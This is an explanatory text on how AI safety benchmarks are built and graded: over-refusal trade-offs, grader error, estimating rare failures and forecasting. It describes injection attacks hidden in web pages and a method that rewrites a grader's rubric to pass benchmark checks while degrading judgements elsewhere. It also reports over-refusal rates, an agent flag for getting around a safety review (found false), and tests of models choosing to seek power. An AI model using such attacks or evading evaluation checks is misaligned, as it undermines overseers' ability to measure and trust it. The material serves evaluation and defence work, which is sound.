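Qwen's two large changes are too big to be chance, but many of the smaller differences could be. Both models are small and old, and Commey wrote the prompts, tasks and checks. Qwen's baseline on extraction was low mostly because the minimal prompt did little to require pure JSON. The document checks tested for citation marks and expected words, so the fall from 26 to 9 does not prove that Qwen gave more false answers. The experiment shows that such reversals can happen, but it does not measure how often they happen with current models and carefully written prompts.

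### When neither the model nor the prompt has changed

Output can deteriorate even when the model and prompt stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three faults in the systems that ran its Claude models. On 5 August, these systems began sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change in how the company spread traffic between servers then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some users were affected much more than others because their follow-up messages tended to go to the same server.

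The two other faults came from changes on 25 and 26 August. One was a wrong setting that occasionally made very unlikely text probable, so an answer in English might contain a Thai greeting, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The other came from new code for choosing each next *token*, the short piece of text that a model produces at each step. The new code exposed a hidden bug in the compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips, and this bug sometimes made the system drop the most probable token. Whether the bug appeared depended on what else the chip had been doing and even on whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

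An offline test that loads the candidate model on a healthy server would have missed the routing fault, because the fault was not in the model. Running the test through the live system could have caught it, but only if the test was sensitive enough. If misrouted requests failed 10 percentage points more often than others, a fault affecting 0.8% of requests would lower the overall pass rate by 0.08 points, which ordinary noise would hide. If it affected 16% of requests, the drop would be 1.6 points.

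Anthropic acknowledges that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, which missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users began reporting problems in early August, but their reports were hard to distinguish from the usual complaints and seemed contradictory, because the faults affected models and platforms at different rates. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The company had corrected the routing on its own platforms by 16 September, six weeks after the error began.

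Anthropic has since developed tests that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users. It also now checks for unexpected characters whenever it deploys a change. This check is easy to run and could well have caught the Thai greeting, but a reply from the wrong server may contain no error that is as easy to detect.

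## Building and grading a safety benchmark

A program can't measure a response's safety the way it can count its words. Someone has to decide what "safe" means for a reply to a distressed teenager, for example, and write a rule clear enough that different people would grade the same reply the same way. The developer also has to find suitable prompts, choose the model's settings and check that the grader applies the rule correctly. All of these choices affect the score.

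Official guidance covers much of this work. NIST's draft on automated benchmarks divides it into choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives more detailed steps. These are mainly for capability tests and exclude tests of refusals and behavioural tendencies, but most of them suit safety tests too. NIST's newer draft framework, TEVV-Athlon (2026), also starts with objectives. Corporate Compliance Insights concludes from it that organisations should care less about whether a system "passed" than about whether the test revealed what they needed to know.

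### Turning a policy into a test

Suppose a policy forbids a model from encouraging disordered eating in users under 18. Graders could not apply that sentence consistently. They might disagree about a reply that gives a 15-year-old wrestler general advice on reaching a weight class. The developer has to turn the policy into criteria. A response might fail if it sets a target weight, suggests skipping meals or praises rapid weight loss, and pass if it explains how much a growing athlete needs to eat and suggests talking to a doctor. If two people then grade the same 50 responses independently, their disagreements will show which criteria are still unclear.

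The International Network advises evaluators to state what a definition excludes and to measure its components separately. OpenAI reports separate scores in its under-18 tests of GPT-6 Astra, which have six categories: eating disorders, self-harm, sexual content, gore, emotional reliance, and age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six. The policy for these tests is stricter than the one for adults. For example, the model should refuse romantic role-play with a 15-year-old. The same response can therefore pass for an adult and fail for a minor, so the grader needs to know the user's age as well as the prompt.

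A developer must also decide what counts as success. OpenAI's main measure for GPT-6 Astra is the *safe completion rate*, the share of cases in which neither the model's response nor its actions break OpenAI's policies. A model can pass without refusing if it answers the harmless part of a request and leaves out the rest. But an evasive, unhelpful answer can also pass, so the developer needs to measure usefulness too.

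Changing the policy or the grader changes the test. OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare scores across system cards, because policies, graders and datasets change over time. To compare a candidate with an older model, the developer has to run both on the current version of the test.

### Where the prompts come from

| Source of prompts | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
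| Experts write them | Each prompt can target one clause of the policy | Slow, and limited to what the experts think of |
| A language model generates them | Thousands of variations at low cost | Variations may resemble one another more than they resemble real requests |
| Attackers write them to defeat a model | Show how a model behaves under pressure | Difficulty depends on which models the attackers practised on |
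| Real users wrote them | Contain people's own words and problems | Raise privacy concerns and omit uses that do not exist yet |

OpenAI's Production Benchmarks belong in the last row. They represent real conversations that its existing models handled badly, and OpenAI introduced them after models had nearly reached the maximum score on its earlier tests.

OpenAI sometimes mixes its sources. To test the separate system that watches for misuse of GPT-6 Astra in biology and cybersecurity, it combined borderline cases from real traffic, conversations that its investigators wanted the system to catch, and generated examples of behaviour it had not seen in real use. Generated prompts help fill such gaps, but the combined score depends on the proportions of the mix. Reporting a separate score for each source avoids this problem.

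An automated attacker called GPT-Red writes the prompts for OpenAI's instruction-hierarchy tests. In these tests, the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, such as those in the system prompt. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of these attempts. GPT-Red also hides instructions in material that the model reads while working, such as a web page. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of those attacks, up from 96.23%.

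These figures probably overstate the model's resistance to attacks, because OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train it. Gray Swan, an outside company, tested GPT-6 Astra on 1,810 hidden-instruction attacks from its own collection. It estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had the 0.21% chance of success that OpenAI's test implies, and attempts were independent, the figure would be about 3%. Both tests show a large improvement, but the model failed more often against the outside attacks.

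### One response or a whole conversation

In the simplest safety test, the model receives one prompt and writes one response. The developer can add earlier messages before the prompt, and OpenAI's standard tests grade only the final response to such a conversation. Every candidate model answers the same input, so the models are easy to compare. But another model may have written the earlier replies, and the candidate's own replies might have led the conversation elsewhere.

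To test a candidate model on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, OpenAI has a simulated user hold a long conversation with it. The simulated user reacts to each reply and tries, in a realistic way, to draw out a bad one. A grader checks every message the model writes. This method can reveal a model whose replies are good at first but gradually get worse under pressure. However, candidates are harder to compare because each ends up in different conversations, and the result also depends on how convincing the simulated user is.

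OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that are safe, but not the share of conversations that are safe throughout. With ten replies per conversation and 90% of messages safe, about 35% of conversations would be safe throughout if failures were independent, and close to 90% if failures clustered in a few conversations. Someone concerned about vulnerable users would want both numbers.

Results from simulations can also differ from those in real use. In August 2026, OpenAI replaced the default model in ChatGPT with new versions of GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.1% on the self-harm simulations, down from its predecessor's 96.7%. The share of unsafe messages had tripled, a statistically significant increase. However, OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm during its online experiments, and it released the model while promising to investigate the disparity. Both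 results could be right, because the simulated users push harder than most real ones and an online experiment may contain too few conversations about self-harm to reveal a change.

### Settings, repeated runs and uncertainty

A capability test often measures the best a model can do, whereas a safety test should usually measure how the model behaves for its users. In its August tests, OpenAI therefore measured capabilities at the highest reasoning setting and safety at the lowest, which accounts for the vast majority of use. It runs the Production Benchmarks without ChatGPT's additional safeguards because it wants the model itself to behave well. For the under-18 tests of GPT-6 Astra, however, it kept the age-specific protections on. Scores with and without safeguards measure different things, so the developer has to report whether it used them.

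Prompts and grading instructions usually need adjusting after a first look at the output. The International Network considers making these adjustments on the items that produce the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation, though it adds that the absolute numbers matter more than the percentages. With 200 conversations, this split would leave only about 50 for the published result.

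The International Network also recommends starting with small trial runs and keeping complete logs, including the grader's judgements. Set-up mistakes are easy to make. OpenAI published GPT-6 Astra's health scores on 3 September and revised them 19 days later because it had misconfigured the test.

OpenAI's August results show how much uncertainty a small test leaves. On the extremism part of the Production Benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.6% and its predecessor 94.3%. All six published extremism scores match a whole number of passes out of 53, so the set probably contains 53 conversations, or a multiple of 53. If it contains 53, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 48 safe responses and its predecessor gave 50. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.6 Sol then runs from about 80% to 96%, and OpenAI was right to report no significant difference. But the lack of a significant difference does not show that the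 models are equally safe, because with 53 conversations per model, a developer would usually miss a doubling of the failure rate from 5% to 10%.

Models can respond differently to the same prompt, so it helps to collect several responses to each. Running 53 conversations 20 times would produce 1,060 grades, but they would still cover only 53 situations. NIST's AI 800-3 report distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the questions in a test, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on the wider range of questions they represent. Repeated runs make the estimate of benchmark accuracy more precise, but a precise estimate of generalized accuracy requires more questions. The report recommends statistical models that separate variation between questions from variation between repeated answers, and demonstrates them on 22 language models and three benchmarks.

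### Why hard tests do not give everyday failure rates

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on two sets of requests for severely dangerous help with biology. On the main set, the model responded safely 94.3% of the time. On the second set, which automated attackers had written to get past earlier models, it refused only 10.3% of the time. The results depended on how OpenAI chose the prompts, and neither figure estimates how often the model fails in everyday use.

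The everyday rate depends on how common such requests are. If a share h of all conversations resemble those in the test, the model fails on a share r of those, and it fails on a share u of all others, its overall failure rate is

h · r + (1 − h) · u

A hard test measures only r, the failure rate on conversations like those in the test. A model might fail on 10% of the test and never fail elsewhere. If 1 conversation in 100 resembles the test, that model fails in 1 conversation in 1,000 overall. If only 1 in 10,000 resembles it, the model fails in 1 in 100,000. It scores 90% on the test in both cases. This is why OpenAI attaches a caution to its error rates on the Production Benchmarks, the under-18 tests and the mental-health simulations.

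Developers use hard tests because ordinary prompts produce too few failures to study or compare. But the choice of prompts can exaggerate progress, including when they come from conversations that users flagged for factual errors. GPT-6 Astra refused 98.2% of attacks in one test, compared with 10.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same attacks, but the attackers had practised on OpenAI's past models. To make the comparison fairer, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used to train GPT-6 Astra.

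### Harmless requests that look harmful

A model that refuses every request would score 100% on a test of only harmful requests. A safety benchmark therefore also needs harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. For example, a parent might ask which cleaning products give off toxic gas if mixed by accident, while another user might ask which ones give off toxic gas that would make a flatmate ill. The two requests share most of their words, so a model that reacts to "toxic gas" will get one of them wrong. Refusing the parent's request is an *over-refusal*.

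Safety and over-refusal often trade off against each other. Imagine a model that estimates the risk of each request and refuses those above a cutoff. Moving the cutoff might give these results:

| Cutoff | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 99% | 20% |
| Medium | 95% | 5% |
| Loose | 85% | 1% |

These points form a curve when plotted on a graph. Moving from the loose cutoff to the strict one raises the safety score by 14 points without making the model any better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If the model's judgement improves, the whole curve moves, and the model might handle 99% of harmful requests safely while refusing only 5% of harmless ones. A change that improves one measure without worsening the other is called a *Pareto improvement*.

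According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is a Pareto improvement in this sense. Its results in biology are less clear-cut. The table shows how the model behaves without additional safeguards. "Dual-use" requests are those that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

| Model | Severe requests handled safely | Dual-use requests handled safely | Harmless requests not over-refused |
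|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 95.8% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 98.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 97.0% | 97.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 99.8% | 98.0% | 96.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 98.5% | 96.2% | 95.8% |

GPT-6 Astra does better than GPT-5.5 Thinking in every column. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, it almost eliminates unsafe responses to severe requests, but its over-refusal rate doubles from 1.1% to 2.2%. SecureBio, an outside organisation, found the same pattern when it tested the models with their safeguards on, using its own benchmark, BioTIER. GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of harmless requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. So the general improvement OpenAI reports does not extend to biology.

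The trade-off may still be worthwhile. If 10 of every 10,000 biology requests were severe and the rates in the table held, GPT-6 Astra would refuse about 110 more harmless requests than GPT-5.6 Sol and give about 0.5 fewer unsafe responses, which is roughly 200 extra refusals for each unsafe response prevented. Refusing 200 harmless requests from students and researchers might be justified if it prevented one serious contribution to a biological weapon, but not if it prevented one mildly improper answer. The real rates will differ from those on a test, and the benchmark doesn't measure how much each kind of error matters.

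Without the harmless requests, a developer can easily misread a good safety score. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, resisted attacks much better than earlier models, but OpenAI notes that some of its higher scores may come from a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. It is better to report the safety score and the score on harmless requests separately than to average them, since a model that refuses everything would still average 50%.

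### When most of the grader's flags are wrong

Two figures describe how well a grader detects failures. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real failures that it flags, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of good responses that it wrongly flags. When failures are rare, most of the responses a grader flags can be good ones, even if its sensitivity is 90% and its false-positive rate is 1%. For example, if 0.1% of 100,000 responses are failures, the grader would flag about 90 of the 100 failures and 999 of the 99,900 good responses, so only about 8% of its flags would be correct.

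| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good responses | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All responses | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The grader flags 1.09% of responses, almost 11 times the true failure rate, and only about 8% of the flagged responses are real failures. It still classifies 99% of responses correctly, but a grader that never flagged anything would classify 99.9% correctly. Overall agreement with human graders is therefore a poor check when failures are rare, and the developer needs to measure sensitivity and the false-positive rate separately.

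If both are known, the developer can work back to the true failure rate. The flagged rate is the sum of the failures that the grader catches and the good responses that it wrongly flags:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the example this is (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or 0.1%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

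The formula becomes unstable when failures are rare, because it subtracts two almost equal numbers. If the false-positive rate is 1% but the developer believes it is 0.9%, the estimated failure rate is 0.21%, about twice the true value. If the developer believes it is 1.1%, the estimate is slightly below zero.

Measuring the false-positive rate accurately enough requires checking many responses by hand. Suppose people confirm that 2,000 responses are good, and the grader flags 20 of them. The 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 0.6% to 1.5%, so the corrected failure rate could be anything from zero to more than 0.5%. Measuring the false-positive rate to within 0.05 percentage points would take about 150,000 hand-checked responses. With that much checking, the developer could have people count the failures directly instead of using the grader.

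The same grader works well on a hard test. If the true failure rate is 20%, the grader flags 18.8% of responses, and 96% of those flags are correct. With the same uncertainty about its false-positive rate, the corrected estimate ranges only from about 19.5% to 20.4%.

When failures are rare, the most practical remedy is to have people read every flagged response. In the example, they would read 1,089 responses and find 90 failures. When OpenAI tested dots, its personal agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, an automated check flagged one attempt to get around a safety review and one attempt to exploit a planted weakness. Manual review found that both flags were false.

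Reading the flagged responses does not reveal the ten failures that the grader missed. They are scattered among 98,911 other responses, and a random sample of 1,000 of these would probably contain none. A developer can insert known failures to measure the grader's sensitivity, but people tend to insert obvious ones, which the grader may catch more often than real failures.

A developer can also combine human grades for a sample with machine grades for the full set. The International Network suggests doing this with *prediction-powered inference*. In its basic form, the evaluator takes the average machine grade over all responses and adds the average difference (human grade minus machine grade) on a random sample. If the machine grades give a failure rate of 12% but are on average 3 percentage points too high on the sample, the corrected estimate is 9%. This works well for common failures,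 but a random sample is informative only if it contains some failures.

False positives are also a problem when a model must withstand many attacks. In OpenAI's multi-turn attack tests, a model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help on every attempt. If the grader had an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each response, a perfectly safe model facing 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of failing. OpenAI acknowledges that the grader must be robust as well as the model, and expects scores to vary more as the number of attempts grows.

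Comparing two models with the same grader cancels the grader's error only if its error rates are the same for both models. If a candidate model's unfamiliar writing style raises the grader's false-positive rate from 1% to 1.2%, the share of its responses that are flagged rises by as much as if its true failure rate had risen from 0.1% to more than 0.3%.

### Rubric changes that pass the usual check

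Developers often reword a rubric to make it clearer, then check that a grader using the new version still agrees with human judgements on a benchmark. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this check can miss a large change in how the grader treats material outside the benchmark.

In the experiments, a language model chose the better of two responses according to a rubric, and the researchers measured how often its choice matched a human's. They checked each rubric on one dataset, the benchmark, and then measured its effect on another, the target. A search program had a second language model rewrite the rubric repeatedly. The program kept the versions that did at least as well as the original on the benchmark, and selected from these the one that did worst on the target. It steered the rewriting by presenting some correct judgements on the target as mistakes,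 so the second model was trying to improve the rubric.

The table shows agreement with human judgements for two of the four pairs of datasets, with Qwen3-14B as the grader. Guessing would give 50%.

| Quality judged | Benchmark, original rubric | Benchmark, edited rubric | Target, original rubric | Target, edited rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 72.8% | 73.2% | 61.9% | 52.4% |
| Harmlessness | 68.6% | 70.6% | 82.6% | 54.7% |

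For harmlessness, the edited rubric slightly improved agreement on the benchmark but reduced it by 27.9 percentage points on the target. Reading the rubrics would probably not have exposed the problem, since people and language models tended to prefer the edited versions in blind comparisons. Adding a second benchmark to the check reduced the loss on helpfulness from 9.5 points to 4.3 but did not change the loss on harmlessness. A majority vote of three graders reduced the harmlessness loss only to 25.7 points.

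These figures come from a deliberate attack by someone with access to examples from the target, so honest editing should do less damage. When Ding and colleagues optimised the rubric for the benchmark alone, agreement on the target fell by 1.5 points for helpfulness and rose by 2.4 points for harmlessness, although it fell by 4.7 points on another pair of harmlessness datasets. The graders were also smaller or older than the best available in late 2026. The attack therefore shows how much harm a rubric can hide, but gives little evidence of how often ordinary edits cause it.

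Under one edited rubric, not engaging with a request counted as the safest choice. The grader then favoured refusals and very short replies even when requests were harmless, and a model trained on its judgements refused too much. Paired harmless requests would help catch this fault. A developer can also grade the same stored responses with the old and new rubrics, topic by topic, and read those whose grades changed. Ding and colleagues similarly recommend checking individual cases and a wider range of subjects.

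### Correcting a known bias towards length

A developer can correct some scoring biases if they are regular enough. HealthBench is a public benchmark that grades answers about health against rubrics, and HealthBench Professional is a version for clinicians' questions. A long answer has more opportunities to meet the criteria, so it may score higher without being more useful. OpenAI estimated this effect by running several of its models at different levels of verbosity. It now reports

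adjusted score = raw score − k · (length − 2,000) / 500

where length is the average number of characters in a response and k is the number of points that 500 extra characters tend to add. The value of k is 1.47 for HealthBench Professional and 2.99 for HealthBench. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points. OpenAI does not tell the models about the adjustment.

On HealthBench Professional, the correction changes which of two models comes out ahead:

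| Model | Raw score | Average length in characters | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.1 | 3,228 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 59.5 | 1,573 | 60.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.2 | 3,185 | 64.7 |

GPT-6 Sol's answers are less than half as long as GPT-5.6 Sol's, and it scores 4.6 points lower before the adjustment and 0.3 points higher after it. GPT-6 Astra scores highest of the seven OpenAI models compared, with or without the adjustment.

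The correction assumes that each additional 500 characters has the same effect, which may not hold for very short answers. On the main HealthBench test, GPT-6 Sol's answers averaged only 977 characters, and its adjusted score was 53.2, 3.8 points below GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI says such answers are shorter than those it used to calibrate the correction and cover fewer of the details in the rubrics. Clinicians would have to read the answers to find out whether they leave out only padding or also warnings that a patient needs.

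## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

Suppose a candidate model answers 1,000 prompts and the grader finds no failures. A model that fails on average once in 1,000 responses would produce the same result 37% of the time. The result therefore limits how high the failure rate could plausibly be, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero.

Let p be the true failure rate. If the responses are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n of them is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

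(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

If none of n test responses is a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. For 1,000 responses without a failure, the bound is 0.3%. The exact formula, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends for small medical trials, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), and it gives 0.299%. A failure rate of 0.3% would mean 300,000 failures in 100 million conversations. To lower the bound to 300 failures, the developer would need a million responses without a failure.

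The 300,000 is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. The 95% means that if the true rate were 0.3% or more, a test of this size would have at most a 5% chance of finding no failures. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter two-sided interval, which at 95% confidence puts the bound at about 3.7/n, or 0.37% for 1,000 responses.

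Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, object to published evaluations that report a count of zero as if it were a measured rate. One of their examples is a study that found no misgrading by a version of OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 trials. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.11%.

### What the rule takes for granted

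The rule treats the 1,000 responses as independent. But a developer might write 50 prompts and have a language model reword each of them in 20 ways. If the rewordings of a prompt always pass or fail together, the test has only 50 independent cases, and the bound rises to about 6%. If the correlation within each group is only 0.1, the 1,000 prompts are equivalent to about 345 independent ones, and the bound is about 0.9%. Collecting many responses to one prompt raises a similar problem. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, warns that a temporary fault in the system serving the model can affect several responses at once, which makes the calculated uncertainty too small.

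The prompts must also be a random sample of what users will ask. Suppose 1% of real conversations are in languages that the test leaves out, and the candidate fails in half of them. Its true failure rate is then at least 0.5%, which is above the supposed upper bound, and testing more prompts in the languages already covered would not reveal this. But if the test is deliberately hard, the failure rate in everyday use is probably well below the bound.

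Finally, the grader has to recognise failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. In a language model evaluation, that thoroughness depends on the grader's sensitivity. If the grader catches 60% of failures, the bound becomes 3 / (0.6 · n), or 0.5% for 1,000 prompts. If it never catches a particular kind of failure, a count of zero puts no limit on how often that kind occurs.

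### The chance of failure on one prompt

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a good response one time and a faulty one the next. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a prompt's *elicitation probability* as the chance that a response to it shows a specified fault. An evaluator can estimate this probability by sampling many responses to the prompt. If 3 of 10,000 responses show the fault, the estimate is 0.03%.

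A model's failure rate is its chance of failing on each prompt, averaged over all prompts, and very different models can have the same average. For example, Model C might have the same small chance of failing on every prompt, while Model D almost always fails on 1 prompt in 1,000 and never on the rest.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability on most prompts | 0.09% | 0% |
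| Elicitation probability on 1 prompt in 1,000 | 0.09% | 90% |
| Average failure rate | 0.09% | 0.09% |

A test with one response to each of 1,000 prompts can't reliably distinguish these models, because each has a 41% chance of producing no failures. With 100 responses to each prompt, the difference would be obvious. Model C would produce about 90 failures, spread over about 86 prompts. Model D would produce about 90 failures for each of its bad prompts in the test, though the test has a 37% chance of containing no bad prompts.

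A user who gets a faulty answer from Model C can ask again and will almost certainly get a sound one, but Model D will probably fail again. Model D may be easier to repair, since its bad prompts may have something in common that the developer can train against. Attackers have reason to share Model D's bad prompts with each other. Model C has no such prompts, but an attacker who repeats any forbidden request 1,000 times has a 59% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

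Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much repeating a request affects whether a model ever gives a harmful response. They gave five openly available models 313 undisguised harmful requests. They first took one response per request, with the model choosing the most probable token at each step, and then randomly sampled 10,000 responses per request. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one response a grader judged harmful.

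| Model | One response | 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of this increase may come from errors by the grader, itself a language model, because even rare false flags add up over 10,000 responses. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the grader seldom wrongly flagged that model's responses, but it may have wrongly flagged other models' responses more often. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such graders can make mistakes.

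The models' ranking also depended on the number of responses per request. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more once each request had 1,000 responses. Broadwater similarly found that models that scored comparably on a test with three responses per prompt could fail at substantially different rates when sampled more heavily.

An elicitation probability also depends on the model's settings, especially the *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one prompt at two temperatures and found no harmful responses at 0.7 but four at 1.0. A developer therefore has to estimate these probabilities at the temperature users will get.

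### Forecasting from the worst prompts

Jones and colleagues forecast failures in a deployment much larger than the test, even when the test contains no failures. They use each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a response to it is a failure. Two prompts that have produced only good responses may still differ greatly in this probability, with one failing once in 10,000 responses and the other once in a billion. The highest probabilities in a test indicate how close the model came to failing, and they tend to rise steadily as the number of prompts grows.

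The method forecasts three quantities for a deployment of n prompts:

- *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among the n prompts.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- *Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of the n prompts once, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

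Aggregate risk can be high even when the worst-query risk and the share of prompts above the 50% threshold are negligible. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting the behavior, the worst-query risk is 0.001% and no prompt comes near the threshold, but the aggregate risk is 63%.

The forecast takes five steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each of the m prompts in the test.
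2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A probability of 1% gives a score of −1.53, 50% gives 0.37 and 99% gives 4.60. The score has no upper limit, so extending a trend in the scores can never produce a probability above 100%.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate S, the share of all prompts that would score at least as high as each. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest score stands for about 1 prompt in 1,000 and the tenth-highest for about 1 in 100.
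4. Fit a straight line to these ten points, log S = a · ψ + b.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n, which gives ψ = −(log n + b) / a, and convert this score back into a probability with p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of quantities, the largest values follow one of three patterns as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the *Gumbel* pattern, in which log S falls in a straight line as the score rises. They give some theoretical reasons for this choice, but its main support is how well the forecasts work.

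Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the fitted line gives a probability of 0.0001% for the worst prompt in 100 and 0.01% for the worst in 1,000. Extending it gives these forecasts:

| Number of prompts | Score | Worst-query risk | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% | Within the test |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% | Within the test |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% | Forecast |
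| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 6.5% | Forecast |

Sampling one response to each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have shown no failures. But a deployment of a million prompts is forecast to include one on which the model fails about once in 15 attempts.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts on each of 19 subjects that a model should refuse to help with. They used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the worst-query risk for 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecast with the true value. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both before post-training. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the test scores, so ordinary prompts influenced its forecast as much as the worst ones did.

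The straight-line forecast was within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time. It underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give the developer false confidence. An unbiased method would underestimate the risk about half the time, so the straight-line forecast tends towards caution.

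The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders, or about 250, for the baseline. If this average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, however, and the average error was less than 2 percentage points. Forecasting 1 in a billion when the truth is 1 in a million is off by a factor of 1,000, but it makes no practical difference to a deployment of 10,000 prompts.

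The advantage over the baseline was greater for behaviour frequency. The straight-line forecasts were off by an average factor of about six or seven, and the baseline by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000. A modest underestimate of the highest probabilities leads to an enormous underestimate of how many prompts will cross a high threshold.

In most of these experiments, the researchers calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, because this takes only a single pass through the model. A real answer could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled 100 to 500 responses per prompt and counted those containing the key word. When no test prompt had an elicitation probability above 50% but at least one deployment prompt did, the forecast was correctly above 50% in 75% of cases.

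The method also worked on prompts that were not hostile. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and measured how likely each was to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a misaligned action, such as seeking power, in a multiple-choice question. The forecasts of worst-query risk were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. The researchers note that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does when it can act freely.

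### Making rare failures common enough to count

Estimating a low elicitation probability by sampling the prompt directly takes many responses. If the probability is 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 100,000 responses to see ten failures, and has to repeat this for every other prompt. Angell and colleagues reduce the number of responses needed with *importance sampling*, in which the evaluator samples from a different model that fails more often and then corrects for the difference between the models.

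They obtain the second model by *activation steering*, which changes the model's internal signals while it writes. To make harmful answers more likely, they weaken the signal associated with refusing. They then sample k responses from the steered model, have the grader mark each one, and calculate

estimate = (1 / k) · Σ h · (P / Q)

where h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other. P is the probability that the original model would write exactly that response, and Q is the probability that the steered model would. Suppose the original model fails once in 10,000 responses and the steered model once in 10, and that steering makes every harmful response 1,000 times more likely. Of 1,000 steered responses, about 100 are harmful, and each counts for 1/1,000. The estimate is then 100 × 0.001 / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000, which is the right answer.

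Too much steering makes the estimates erratic, because the steered model then produces harmful responses that the original almost never would. Angell and colleagues limit this by blending the two models' probabilities, or by steering only the first few tokens of a response and generating the rest with the original model. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the best combination of settings.

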